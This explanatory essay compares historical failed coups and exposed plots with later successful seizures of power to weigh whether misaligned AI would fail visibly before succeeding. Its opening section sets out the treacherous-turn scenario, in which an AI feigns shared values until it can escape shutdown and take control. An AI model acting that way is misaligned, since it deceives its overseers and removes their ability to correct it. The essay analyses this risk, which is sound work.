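# Failed coups and exposed conspiracies before successful seizures of power, and what they suggest about early failures by misaligned AI

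## The question and the terms it needs

Some people who took control of a state had already tried publicly and failed. The best-known case is Adolf Hitler. In November 1923 he and his followers launched the Beer Hall Putsch, a rising in Munich that they hoped to extend to Berlin. Police gunfire ended it the next day, and a court convicted him of treason. The putsch had made him and his aims known to Germany nine years before President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933. Within months he had turned the office into a dictatorship.

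Cases like this bear on a dispute in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people expect that AI systems with bad aims would try to seize power while they were still too weak to succeed, and that the failure would alert everyone to the danger. Others expect the first serious attempt to succeed. Nobody has observed an AI trying to take over a country, but many soldiers and politicians have tried, and many of them acted too early.

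### Plots, attempts and exposure

A coup d'état is narrower than a seizure of power. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a worldwide list of coups since 1950, count only "illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to remove the sitting executive. They call a coup successful if the perpetrators, or people acting for them, hold power for at least seven days. They provisionally entered a coup attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, and allowed themselves a week to code the outcome. Hitler fits this definition badly because he held no state office when he tried to seize power in 1923, and the president appointed him chancellor in 1933.

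An invented plot shows where the other terms apply. A colonel and five fellow officers agree to seize the presidential palace and the state broadcaster on a Sunday morning. If the scheme ends before Sunday, it is a coup plot, meaning a conspiracy to stage a coup that somebody stops, or that the conspirators drop, before any open action. (The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois with its own coup data, calls this a "coup conspiracy".) The colonel might be posted abroad and the others lose heart, in which case nobody outside the six ever hears of the plot. Or one of the six might tell his brother-in-law, who works for the security service, and police arrest them all on Friday.

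That conversation with the brother-in-law is the exposure, the moment when people who could stop a plot learn of it. A plot is exposed even if they do nothing about it. The security chief may dismiss the report as gossip from the colonel's rivals and take no action before Sunday.

A failed attempt is a coup or rising that reached open action but did not take power. For example, a colonel sends tanks into the city on Sunday, but another garrison refuses to join him and he is in a cell by evening. Under the seven-day rule, his coup would also count as failed if he took the palace but lost it to loyal troops on Wednesday. If he still governed eight days after the tanks moved, it would count as successful.

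Powell and Thyne's list codes each coup attempt as a success or a failure. It leaves out the Friday arrests because it counts only overt attempts, and that conspiracy never reached open action. The plot that the officers dropped is not on any list. Any success rate computed from open attempts therefore excludes an unknown number of people who considered or planned a coup but stopped, or were stopped, before acting.

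### The turn and the stumble

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. The question is whether weaker misaligned systems would fail early and visibly enough for people to prevent a stronger one from seizing power. A warning shot is a visible failure or harm that shows people a danger while they can still prevent the worst of it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how the warning might never come. He called the scenario the treacherous turn: "While weak, an AI behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)." Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation, forms a singleton (that is, takes over the world), and begins to optimize everything according to its own final values.

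Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, describe an AI takeover in three stages. At low intelligence, the AI does what people want because it can manage only simple tasks in which its values and theirs do not conflict. At an intermediate level, it realizes that its values differ from theirs, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can successfully pretend to share theirs. At a high level, it takes control so that nobody can reprogram it or shut it down. A colonel planning a coup may similarly feign loyalty until he commands enough forces to carry it out.

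*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is widely discussed, gives two reasons why a misaligned AI would behave well at first. If its operators can still switch it off, it has reason to look friendly. It also does better by trading and coordinating with others while it is too weak to take what it wants by force. This second kind of good behaviour requires no pretence, so there may be no deception to detect.

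Baum and colleagues also named the rival hypothesis, the sordid stumble. Under this hypothesis, an AI that lacks human-desirable values will reveal this through its behavior before it can deceive people about its values. They attributed the idea to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who they said had not named it.

Goertzel argued something a little different in his own 2015 essay, which is on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). His Value Learning Thesis concerns a system that grows from below human intelligence to the human level, is taught some variety of human values consistently and thoroughly through real interactions with people, and has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. He argued that such a system will very likely end up actually holding those values, because it is easier for a learner with limited resources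 to have them than to fake them: "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated."

That claim describes what happens when the teaching goes well, not whether an AI with bad values would give itself away. Baum and colleagues find the further claim in Goertzel's journal article *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, which defends the same thesis. In their account, an AI is likely to misbehave before it has learned that the behaviour is undesirable and before it has learned to fake desirable behaviour. People would still be smarter than the AI and in control at that stage, so they would see through it, and a long intermediate stage of successful pretending would probably not occur. Because of its condition about computing power, the thesis as Goertzel stated it does not cover a system with capacity to spare. He also allowed that it might hold better for some designs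 than for others.

In *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) granted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn in principle, but saw "no reason to expect it to be especially likely". He suggested experimenting with AIs below human level to find out under what conditions agents tend to turn on their makers.

Nobody has to back one hypothesis outright. Baum and colleagues put the disagreement into a risk model in which one factor is the chance that people fail to contain a dangerous AI. That chance is a weighted average:

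P = W(turn) × P(turn) + W(stumble) × P(stumble)

The two weights express how much one believes each hypothesis, and they add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that containment fails 90% of the time if AIs behave as Bostrom fears and 20% of the time if they stumble. Someone who weights the hypotheses equally should then put the chance of failure at 55%. Baum and colleagues also offered their estimates mainly as illustrations.

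The example includes the 20% because an AI can stumble and still get away with it. Baum and colleagues point out that the turn and the stumble differ only in what the AI does. The outcome also depends on how hard people look, so a clumsy deceiver may succeed if people aren't paying attention, and even a skilled one may fail under scrutiny.

### Four claims in one argument

The hopeful argument, that early failures will save us, is really four claims, and people often run them together:

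1. A failure comes before any success.
2. People see the failure.
3. They read it correctly.
4. They act on it well enough to prevent the next attempt.

The argument needs all of them. If each holds with a probability of 80%, given that the ones above it hold, the whole chain holds with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. And 80% is generous for some of them. (People might also prevent disaster with no early failure to learn from, but that would be a different argument.)

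To find out whether a failure usually comes first, we can take all successful seizures of power, including the undramatic ones, and count how many had a failure before them. The count is evidence about AI only if the reasons that make human plotters move early also apply to AI systems.

History is a much poorer guide to whether people will notice a failure, since historians can write only about failures that somebody noticed. Coups also lead us to overestimate our chances of noticing, because tanks outside a palace are hard to miss, whereas an AI's failed attempt might look like an ordinary software fault in a log that nobody reads. A plot that was never carried out is probably a better comparison, because its discovery depends on whether an informer talks.

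Finding out whether people read a failure correctly requires trial records, cabinet papers and newspapers, and a single well-documented case can be more useful than a long list of dates. Bostrom's book imagines an example involving AI. Accidents with automated machines cause alarm, and engineers respond by making the machines smarter. Cars crash less as they navigate better, and military robots cause less collateral damage as they aim more precisely. People conclude that the smarter the AI, the safer it is. The failures in this story are public, and the lesson people draw from them is supported by data and holds true until AI reaches the level of intelligence at which the relationship reverses.

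Judging whether people then act well enough requires looking at rates over time. Statisticians use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If 100 governments are in office on January 1 and coups remove four during the year, the hazard is roughly 4% a year. Researchers can check whether that rate falls or rises after a failed coup, compared with similar countries that had none. A famous case can show that prevention sometimes fails, but it cannot establish how the rate changes.

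Hitler's coup failed in 1923, and he took power in 1933. His career supports the claim that a failed attempt comes before a successful one, but it counts against the claim that people prevent the next attempt.

### The cases people remember

Famous examples are also subject to a selection effect, the distortion that arises when we know about cases because of their outcome or visibility. People remember the Munich putsch because Hitler took power in 1933. If he had never taken power, mainly specialists would know about it.

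A table with two rows and two columns makes the problem plain. The numbers are invented and describe 500 ambitious officers and politicians.

| | Later took power | Never took power |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed earlier** | 5 (Hitler) | 95 (Wolfgang Kapp, whose 1920 putsch in Berlin collapsed within days) |
| **No earlier failure** | 20 (Idi Amin, who seized Uganda in 1971) | 380 (nearly everyone else) |

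The famous pairs of an early failure and a later triumph all belong in the top left cell. In this invented world, an earlier failure makes no difference to a person's chance of taking power. Of the 100 people who had failed, 5 later took power, as did 20 of the 400 who had not failed, which is 5% of each group. A writer looking for striking pairs would still find five and could write a persuasive chapter about them.

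The table also separates two percentages that are easy to confuse. Of the 25 people who took power, 5 (20%) had failed before. Of the 100 people who failed, 5 (5%) later took power. The 20% is relevant to whether there will be a warning before a takeover. The 5% is relevant to whether the danger persists after a warning, although some of the other 95 will have died or lost interest without anyone having to stop them. The 20% depends on the bottom left cell, which counts the people who took power without failing first. If that cell held nobody, the same five famous pairs would account for every success, and if it held 495 people, they would account for only 1%.

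One also has to decide whether to count by person or by country. Suppose a colonel takes power on his first attempt, a year after a different officer's uprising failed in the same capital. He belongs in the bottom row if we count by person, but the case belongs in the top row if we count by country, because the earlier uprising gave the government a warning. For AI, counting by country seems the closer parallel, since the hope is that one system's failure will alert people to a different and stronger system. Hitler is therefore a less apt example than his fame suggests, because the same man failed and later succeeded.

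The treacherous turn creates a particular difficulty in the bottom row. An AI that cooperated only until it was strong enough to seize power would start in the bottom right cell, alongside systems that will never try anything, and move to the bottom left when it acted. Until then, its clean record would look the same as theirs.

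## Leaders who failed first and took power later

Adolf Hitler, Hugo Chávez, Fidel Castro and Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte all tried to take power, failed publicly, and later ruled their countries. People usually explain such returns in one of three ways: the courts were lenient, the failure made the plotter famous, or he came back with a better method. Each explanation fits some of the four much better than others.

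### Hitler, 1923 to 1933

Hitler planned to take over Munich and then march on Berlin. His model was Benito Mussolini, whose march on Rome a year earlier had ended with his appointment as prime minister. The moment also looked good because French troops had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, and by October a dollar cost billions of marks. In *Beer Halls and Brownshirts*, the historian Evans (2024) writes that events like these persuaded Hitler and his rivals on the Bavarian right that the republic was falling apart.

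Hitler brought his coup forward because of those rivals. He had chosen November 11, the fifth anniversary of the armistice that ended the First World War. Then he learned that the three most powerful men in Bavaria, the state commissioner Gustav von Kahr, the general Otto von Lossow and the police chief Hans von Seisser, would hold a public meeting in the Bürgerbräukeller beer hall on November 8. According to Evans, they meant to announce their own coup against Berlin there. If they went first, Hitler would be following someone else's revolution, so he struck that day, unprepared in Evans's judgement.

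The three men did not expect Hitler that evening, but they knew he wanted a putsch. Two days earlier Kahr had warned the leaders of the paramilitary leagues not to act on their own. The people best placed to stop Hitler also wanted to end the republic, and they objected mainly to him acting before they did.

He captured all three at gunpoint, made them declare their support, and then left the hall to supervise his men elsewhere. Erich Ludendorff, the retired general who was his most prominent backer, let the prisoners go on their word. They turned on Hitler at once. His men had meanwhile made hardly any effort to take the telegraph and telephone centres, the government offices or the main station, which surprised even Kahr. The march through Munich the next day was an attempt to rescue the situation, and it ended in about 30 seconds of shooting that killed 14 putschists and four policemen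 by Evans's count. (Other counts go as high as 16 putschists.)

The court was lenient with Hitler. Greenspan (2024), in *How Hitler’s Failed Beer Hall Putsch Helped Fuel His Rise*, reports that somebody overheard one of the judges calling him a "tremendous chap". The court sentenced him to five years, with parole possible after six months. It also declined to deport him to Austria, where he was still a citizen, because he had served in the German army and considered himself German. He left prison in December 1924, about nine months after the verdict.

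Hitler's trial lasted 24 days, and close coverage in the national press gave him an audience he could not have reached from a Munich beer hall. Smithsonian magazine's *Before He Rose to Power, Adolf Hitler Staged a Coup* recounts that he spoke for more than three hours on the first day and another two at the end, presenting himself as a patriotic soldier put on trial by Germany's real traitors. In prison he wrote most of *Mein Kampf* and received 345 visitors.

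Hitler also changed his method. He concluded that he needed mass support, enough street violence to suppress the Communists and Social Democrats, and the backing of the conservative establishment. According to Evans, he had none of these in 1923 and all of them by 1933. The historian Christopher Browning, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, calls the new approach "the politics of legality". Hitler took office legally but abandoned legality soon afterward.

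The Nation's *The Uncanny Resemblance of the Beer Hall Putsch and the January 6 Insurrection*, an opinion piece, argues that German institutions kept Hitler on the margins until the Depression, and that his trial did not lead directly to his becoming chancellor. The far right won roughly 6% of the vote in May 1924, a month after the verdict. The Nazis won 3% that December and slightly less in 1928. After the crash, they took 18% in 1930 and 37% in July 1932. The article calls for American prosecutors to charge Donald Trump over the riot of January 6, 2021, so its author has a motive for believing that punishment works. The German economy was also recovering while the Nazis were doing badly, so the courts weren't the only reason for their poor results. Still, if the trial made Hitler a national force, half of its effect on voters was gone by December 1924.

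Hitler later called the failure of the putsch perhaps the greatest good fortune of his life. He is not a reliable source on this, since he built an annual ceremony around the putsch and its dead. The election results are consistent with a more modest claim, that the Depression created the opening and that his fame and party-building in the 1920s helped Hitler, rather than another far-right leader, take advantage of it.

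### Chávez, 1992 to 1998

Chávez was a lieutenant colonel of paratroopers when he and fellow officers tried to overthrow the elected president of Venezuela, Carlos Andrés Pérez. They planned to capture Pérez at the airport on his return from Davos on the night of February 3, 1992, while other units rebelled in Maracay, Maracaibo and Valencia. Chávez's task was to take Miraflores, the presidential palace.

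Many people expected a revolt. Caracas Chronicles' *February 4, 1992* (2019) says the officers had been conspiring since December 1982 and needed the ten years to rise to ranks that commanded troops. Military intelligence warned Pérez many times, but he disregarded them. The suspects lost their commands at one point, but the defence minister, Fernando Ochoa Antich, found no indication of a rebellion and gave the commands back. Los Angeles Times' *Loyal Troops Seize Venezuela Coup Leaders*, published the day after the coup, noted that newspapers had been speculating about a revolt for months.

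A captain reportedly revealed the plot to his superiors on February 3, only hours before the coup began. Loyal troops reinforced the airport, so the rebels missed Pérez there and Chávez had to try to capture him at the palace. Machine-gun fire stopped Chávez's men outside, the president escaped through the back, and Chávez surrendered in the morning.

Rebels in Maracay and Valencia were still fighting, so the government let Chávez go on television to tell them to stop. The decision was reasonable and probably saved lives. He appeared in uniform and red beret, took responsibility for the failure and said that the rebels had not achieved their goals "for now". Venezuelans were not used to public figures taking responsibility. Inter Press Service later called the coup a military failure but a resounding political victory.

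Speaking in Congress the same day, Rafael Caldera, a senator and former president, condemned the violence but defended the motives behind it. Caldera won the presidency in 1993, and his government released Chávez in March 1994. Caldera had the case dropped before any court had convicted Chávez, though people often call this a pardon. Chávez therefore left prison with no conviction that could keep him off a ballot.

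Caldera later took much of the blame for Chávez's career, but Caracas Chronicles' *Rafael Caldera and the Unclaimed Paternity of Chavismo* (2025) shows that leniency had wide support among other politicians. Most of the presidential candidates in 1993 wanted to release the officers still in prison, as did some in the Catholic Church, and Congress debated an amnesty. Caldera was more cautious than his rivals and never explicitly promised to drop the charges. He had pardoned left-wing guerrillas in his first presidency, and Venezuela had a tradition of reconciling with its rebels. The public had also come to romanticize the officers, so publicity was partly responsible for the leniency.

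Prison changed Chávez's position among the plotters. *Venezuela 1992-1994, Chávez y los comandantes en Yare*, a Spanish-language journal article, draws on participants' recollections of Yare, the prison where Chávez, who was never sentenced, spent most of his captivity. They remembered reading, debating politics and making new contacts with civilians, but also quarrels among the officers, from which Chávez emerged as the sole leader.

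After his release from prison, Hugo Chávez at first urged supporters to boycott elections, and his movement did not found a party to contest them until 1997. He won the presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote. By then oil prices had collapsed, and so had support for the two parties that had dominated Venezuelan politics for decades.

Of the four leaders, Chávez was the one most clearly helped by failure. Francisco Arias Cárdenas is a good comparison because he was a lieutenant colonel in the same plot and did better on the night of the coup, taking control of Maracaibo. He did not get a television appearance like Chávez's famous one. He became a state governor, ran against Chávez for president in 2000, and lost heavily.

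### Castro, 1953 to 1959

Castro was a 26-year-old lawyer when he attacked the Moncada barracks in Santiago de Cuba on July 26, 1953. Fulgencio Batista had taken power in a coup the year before and cancelled an election in which Castro was running for Congress. Castro planned to capture the garrison's weapons and broadcast a call for a national uprising, while a smaller group attacked another barracks at Bayamo. He picked the weekend of the Santiago carnival, hoping to find the soldiers drunk or asleep.

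Castro's security was far better than that of the Venezuelan officers. He organised the movement in small cells, and most of the attackers learned their target only hours before they set out. The garrison had no warning. The attack failed anyway because a patrol ran into the leading cars outside the gate and raised the alarm, and some of the attackers had got lost in a city they didn't know. He had well over a hundred men against several times as many soldiers, and without surprise they had no chance.

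The army then killed dozens of prisoners. Castro escaped to the hills and survived his capture partly because the lieutenant who found him refused to shoot him. A court heard his case in a hospital room in front of a handful of people, a far smaller audience than Hitler had, and sentenced him to 15 years. He rewrote his defence speech in prison and smuggled it out in pieces, and supporters printed it in 1954 as *History Will Absolve Me*.

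In May 1955 Batista signed an amnesty that freed Castro, who had served less than two years. Batista had just won an election with no real opponent, the prisoners' families had campaigned hard for their release, and he seems to have thought it was safe to let them go. Castro went to Mexico, trained a new force, and landed in eastern Cuba with 82 men in December 1956. The landing nearly failed as the Moncada attack had. The army scattered the men within days, and only about 20 regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains.

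The survivors fought a guerrilla war, which Castro had not planned in 1953. They could lose a skirmish without losing everything, and an underground movement in the cities supplied them with money and recruits. The United States stopped arms shipments to Batista in March 1958, his summer offensive failed, and he fled the country in the first hours of 1959.

The failure at Moncada gave Castro's organisation its name, the 26th of July Movement, and its first martyrs. The killing of the prisoners did Batista lasting damage. But Castro also lost many of his most committed followers and spent nearly two years in prison. Moncada made him famous and contributed to his eventual victory, but Batista's mistakes contributed much more.

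### Louis-Napoleon, 1836 to 1851

Louis-Napoleon, a nephew of Napoleon I, failed twice. In October 1836, aged 28, he appeared at the barracks in Strasbourg with the support of an artillery colonel named Vaudrey. He expected the garrison to rally to his name and march with him on Paris. That summer he had tried to interest the garrison's commander, General Voirol, without success. Vaudrey's regiment cheered him, but an infantry regiment did not, after an officer told the men that he wasn't Napoleon's nephew. The attempt was over in a few hours.

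King Louis-Philippe did not want to put a Bonaparte on trial, so he sent Louis-Napoleon to America by ship. A jury in Strasbourg then acquitted the accomplices, having seen the ringleader go free. Louis-Napoleon was back in Europe within a year.

In August 1840 Louis-Napoleon tried much the same thing at Boulogne. He crossed from England on a hired steamer with about 50 followers, many of them servants in French uniforms, and a captive bird of prey to represent the imperial eagle. The French government had been watching his circle in London and expected some sort of attempt. The officer in charge of the barracks refused to join him. The invaders ran for the beach, their boat capsized, and rescuers pulled the prince out of the sea.

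This time the Chamber of Peers, the upper house of parliament, tried him. He told the peers that he represented "a principle, a cause, a defeat", meaning popular sovereignty, the Empire and Waterloo. They sentenced him to life in a fortress, where he spent nearly six years and wrote a pamphlet on ending poverty. In 1846 he escaped by walking out of the gate dressed as a workman, with a plank on his shoulder.

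The revolution of February 1848 then removed the king and gave the vote to all adult men. In December Louis-Napoleon won the presidential election with about 74% of the vote. Many of his voters were peasants who knew hardly any name on the ballot except Napoleon. The constitution barred a second consecutive term, and when the Assembly fell short of the three-quarters majority needed to change it, he used the presidency to prepare a coup. He put a reliable general in charge of the war ministry and his own people in charge of the police. On December 2, 1851, troops occupied Paris while the police arrested leading deputies in their beds, and a year later he became emperor.

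Louis-Napoleon had asked soldiers to disobey their officers in 1836 and 1840, but in 1851 they only had to follow orders. He probably succeeded in spite of his earlier failures, which had exposed him to ridicule. They had kept his claim to rule in the newspapers, but the Bonaparte name helped him more than anything he had done before 1848.

### Failures that ended the bid

Leaders who failed and never took power later are just as instructive, but less well known. Wolfgang Kapp was a German civil servant who, with General Walther von Lüttwitz, tried to overthrow the republic in March 1920. The government had advance notice. Lüttwitz had confronted President Friedrich Ebert with demands, and the defence minister had ordered Kapp's arrest. A brigade of troops marched into Berlin anyway, and the government fled. Kapp could not govern because workers called a general strike, senior officials ignored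 his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. After four days he gave up and escaped to Sweden. He returned in 1922 to face trial and died in custody before it began.

The courts were about as lenient with Kapp's side as with Hitler. Only one leading participant went to prison, but nobody from the group went on to rule Germany.

Ludendorff is an even closer comparison, since he was tried alongside Hitler in 1924. He had been far more famous than Hitler before the putsch, the same newspapers covered him at the trial, and the court acquitted him. He also sought power legally sooner than Hitler did, but when he ran for president in 1925, he got about 1% of the vote.

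Colonel Talat Aydemir commanded the army's officer school in Ankara. In February 1962 he learned that the high command planned to transfer him and his allies, so he led his cadets and other units in a revolt before he lost command of them. Prime Minister İsmet İnönü promised that nobody would be punished if the rebels went home, and they did. The army retired Aydemir and parliament passed an amnesty. In May 1963 he tried again with the cadets and briefly held the radio station, but loyal troops defeated him by morning. A court sentenced him to death, and he was hanged in July 1964.

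| Leader | Sentence | Time in custody | From first failure to power | How power came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | 5 years | About 13 months, including the wait for trial | 9 years | Appointment as chancellor |
| Chávez | None, case dropped | About 2 years | Nearly 7 years | Election |
| Castro | 15 years | Under 2 years | 5½ years | Guerrilla war |
| Louis-Napoleon | None in 1836, life in 1840 | Nearly 6 years after 1840, then escape | 12 years | Election, then a coup from office |
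| Kapp | None, died before trial | A few weeks | Never | |
| Ludendorff | Acquittal | Little | Never | |
| Aydemir | None in 1962, death in 1963 | About a year before execution | Never | |

### Leniency

All four leaders who returned had been treated leniently, at least if we count sparing Louis-Napoleon's life. We should expect this in almost any set of leaders who returned, because a dead man cannot come back and a man in prison rarely can. The useful comparison is with cases where leniency was not followed by a return, and the bottom three rows of the table contain many of them.

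Aydemir's case is the best evidence for punishing failed plotters severely. Turkey spared him after his coup attempt in 1962, and he tried again. His execution ruled out a third attempt. But his case also shows that mercy gives a plotter little more than another chance, since he repeated the same approach.

Harsher punishment might have changed more in some cases than in others. Had Castro served his full 15 years, he would have been in prison until 1968, and it is hard to imagine the Cuban revolution taking the same course without him. The effect of a full term is less clear for Hitler. Five years from the date of the verdict would have ended in April 1929, six months before the Wall Street crash. His party might have fallen apart without him, which is a serious argument for a full term, but deportation looks like the bigger missed opportunity. The historian Benjamin Carter Hett told Greenspan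 that deportation "might have really changed history" and that the court had no jurisdiction to rule it out.

Harshness can backfire too. Batista's soldiers gave Castro martyrs by killing prisoners after Moncada, and a cleaner victory would have served Batista better.

### Publicity

Publicity from the failed coup explains Chávez's later rise to power well. Hardly any Venezuelans outside the army knew who he was before the attempt on February 4, 1992, and nearly everyone did by that evening. Publicity partly explains the rise of Hitler and Castro. It explains little about Louis-Napoleon's, because the Bonaparte name was famous before he was born.

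Kapp and Ludendorff show that publicity alone is not enough. Both had plenty, but Kapp became known for being unable to govern, and Ludendorff's fame did not win him votes. A failed coup seems to help its leader when the public likes what it sees of him and conditions later become bad enough that people want him in power. Hitler had some public approval from 1924 but had to wait six years for conditions to become bad enough. Chávez's opportunity came as the old parties lost their voters, and it still existed in 1998.

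The selection effect probably makes publicity look more important than it was, since any list of famous men will include many failures that attracted attention.

### A change of method

All four won with a different plan from the one that had failed. Hitler went from a putsch to elections and backroom deals, Chávez from a coup to an election, and Castro from a single assault to a long guerrilla war. Louis-Napoleon first repeated his plan, at Boulogne, and failed again. Aydemir also repeated his and was hanged for it. Of the three explanations, a change of plan fits these cases best.

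These cases complicate the comparison with coups. Of the first attempts, only Chávez's clearly meets Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, and none of the four later successes does. One was an appointment, one an election and one a guerrilla victory, and Louis-Napoleon was already the sitting executive in 1851. A government that had learned only to guard its barracks and radio stations would not have been prepared for any of them.

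Changing methods did not guarantee success, since Ludendorff changed his and still failed. A later success also doesn't show that the leader learned from the earlier failure. Hitler did draw conclusions from Munich, and his later conduct fits them. But Louis-Napoleon needed two failures and a revolution that he had no part in, and Chávez spent his first three years out of prison telling people not to vote. Each of these three may have succeeded less because he learned from failure than because he kept trying until circumstances gave him a way to take power.

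### The beaten man looks harmless

Failure also made at least three of these leaders look finished, which affects whether people read a warning correctly. After the Munich putsch, the *New York Times* reported that it "definitely eliminates Hitler and his National Socialist followers", a line that Greenspan quotes. Ten years later, German conservatives helped Hitler into office because they thought they could control him in a coalition. Batista felt secure when he released Castro. In 1848 the politician Adolphe Thiers backed Louis-Napoleon for president and supposedly called him a cretin whom he and his friends would lead by the nose. Thiers was among the deputies arrested in Louis-Napoleon's 1851 coup.

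Everybody in these cases knew what the man had tried to do, but they treated his failure as evidence about his ability and paid too little attention to what the attempt showed about his aims. Dismissing someone after a failed coup is understandable, because most people who fail at one never become a serious threat again. It is a mistake when the person can improve, find better allies or meet a weaker opponent.

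### Yoon and Bolsonaro

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried to extend power he already held. Late on December 3, 2024, he declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to surround the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through and voted the decree down within hours (KSL, *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

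The punishment so far has been much harsher than Weimar's. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and the ruling is due on January 26, 2027 (Anews, *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence*, 2026). A shorter sentence of seven years became final in July, when the Supreme Court upheld it (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On December 4, 2026, an appeals court reduced another sentence from 30 years to 23, in a case about drones that Yoon had ordered into North Korea in the hope of provoking a response that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

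South Korean prosecutors have also charged many people besides Yoon. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* reports that five senior commanders received sentences of between nine and 18 years. Courts acquitted 15 lower-ranking defendants of insurrection in their first trials. In November the Supreme Court narrowed the crime by requiring proof that a defendant at least accepted the undermining of the constitutional order. Lower courts will probably apply that standard to Yoon too, though he will find it harder than a subordinate to claim that he didn't know the plan's purpose.

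Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Prosecutors said he then led a plot to stay in power that included plans to kill Lula. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years and three months, and the conviction became final that November. He is 71 and in poor health, and has been serving the sentence at home since March 2026, after a bout of pneumonia. Congress has passed a law that could shorten his sentence, but the court suspended it and on December 4 began an online vote on whether it is constitutional, with a deadline of December 15 (Newsday, *Brazil's Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's 27-year sentence*, 2026). Even a vote to uphold the law would not automatically shorten any sentence (Mann, *Brazil Court Weighs Bolsonaro Sentence Law*, 2026).

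Bolsonaro cannot run for office until eight years after he finishes his sentence, so at his age he will probably never run again. His movement remained competitive despite this severe punishment. From custody he named his son Flávio as a candidate for president, and Jovem Pan's *Um ano após prisão, Bolsonaro volta ao hospital e tenta reduzir pena* reports that Flávio won the first round in October 2026 before losing the runoff to Lula. Although a victory for Flávio would have been an ordinary election result rather than a seizure of power, the same was true of Chávez's victory.

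It is too early to say that either man's failure ended his bid for power. Two years after their first attempts, none of the four earlier leaders looked like a future ruler. Hitler was banned from speaking in much of Germany, Chávez was still in prison, Castro had just arrived in Mexico, and Louis-Napoleon was in exile. But they were young enough to wait for another chance. Chávez, the oldest at his first attempt, was 37, while Yoon is in his mid-sixties.

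### What four chosen cases can show

Any one of the four cases is enough to prove that a public failure, even with a conviction and a prison term, does not always remove the danger. Together, they also show several ways that plotters later gained power, most of them through institutions the plotters had first tried to overthrow. Knowing these routes is useful to anyone deciding what to watch after a failed attempt.

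We can't estimate from these cases how often leaders who fail later take power. Adding Kapp, Ludendorff and Aydemir doesn't fix this, because a different writer could have picked 30 more like them. To calculate a rate, someone would have to start with a list of failures compiled without regard to what happened later, then follow every leader on it to the end of his career.

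## Successful coups that followed a discovered plot or a failed rising

A failed coup is a warning to the government even if the coup's leader never tries again, because someone else may. In Turkey, South Korea, Iran, Chile and Niger, a government uncovered a plot or defeated a rising and then lost power to a coup. The gap between the two ranged from four days to about two and a half years.

These governments failed to prevent the later coups for different reasons. In Turkey and South Korea, people who could have stopped the plotters did not believe the warnings. Iran's prime minister believed the warning he received, but his response was too narrow. In Chile and Niger, an officer who had helped defeat the first attempt led the next one.

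### Disbelief in Turkey

In December 1957 a Turkish major named Samet Kuşçu told people close to the government that fellow officers were planning to overthrow Prime Minister Adnan Menderes. He was a well-placed source because he had been in touch with the plotters. The authorities arrested a group of suspects, and the case became known as the Nine Officers affair.

The conspiracy was real, and small groups of officers in Istanbul and Ankara had been meeting for several years. But the suspects denied everything, investigators found little written evidence, and a military court acquitted them in 1958. The court punished only Kuşçu, who had reported the plot, sentencing him to two years in prison for inciting the army to revolt. This gave other officers a reason not to inform.

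The acquittals may have been legally correct, since a court has to decide whether the evidence proves guilt, and one informer's word was thin evidence. Menderes had to decide which officers he could trust with troops, and a strong suspicion should have been enough for that decision. He seems to have relied on his good relations with the senior generals, but most of the conspirators were colonels and majors.

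The plotters kept quiet for a while and then rebuilt their network. They wanted a senior figure as their leader and found one in Cemal Gürsel, the commander of the land forces. Colonel Osman Köksal, a member of the group, became commander of the presidential guard. On May 27, 1960, the plotters took Ankara and Istanbul within hours, and a court set up by the new regime later sentenced Menderes to death.

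Most of the men who ran the 1960 coup had not been arrested in 1957, but they came from the same network. The government had released the members it caught and never found the rest.

### Disbelief in South Korea

General Park Chung-hee and a few other officers discussed a coup against President Syngman Rhee in early 1960, but student-led protests forced Rhee out that April before the officers could act. An elected government under Prime Minister Chang Myon took over that summer, and the officers began planning a coup against it instead.

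The plotters drew attention to themselves in September 1960, when sixteen officers confronted one of the country's top generals and demanded his resignation. The army treated this as insubordination and discharged two of them early the next year. One was Kim Jong-pil, the plot's main organiser, who was married to Park's niece. Without military duties, he had more time to work on the plot.

The plotters planned the coup for April 19, 1961, the anniversary of the protests against Rhee. They expected riots that would give them an excuse to bring troops into Seoul, but the city stayed calm and they called the coup off. They then chose May 12, but dropped that date too after an officer revealed the plan.

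By then Chang Myon had heard reports that named Park. He asked the army chief of staff, Chang Do-young, who told him there was nothing to worry about. Chang Do-young had also heard about the plot from Park's side. Accounts disagree about whether he was a conspirator, was waiting to see who would win, or did not take the plot seriously.

The plan leaked again on the night of May 15, a few hours before the coup. Chang Do-young sent only a few dozen military police to block the bridge over the Han River, and about 3,500 rebel marines and paratroopers fought their way across before dawn. The prime minister hid in a convent. President Yun Posun would not support using loyal troops against the rebels, because he feared a civil war that North Korea could exploit. Chang Do-young agreed to head the junta, but in July Park removed him and had him arrested.

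Disbelief can be reasonable when rumours are common, and Seoul was full of coup rumours that year. If a prime minister hears 40 rumours a year and one of them is true, he will be right 39 times by ignoring them all. Chang Myon's mistake was to check this one by asking a single man, when he also needed to find out whether that man was loyal.

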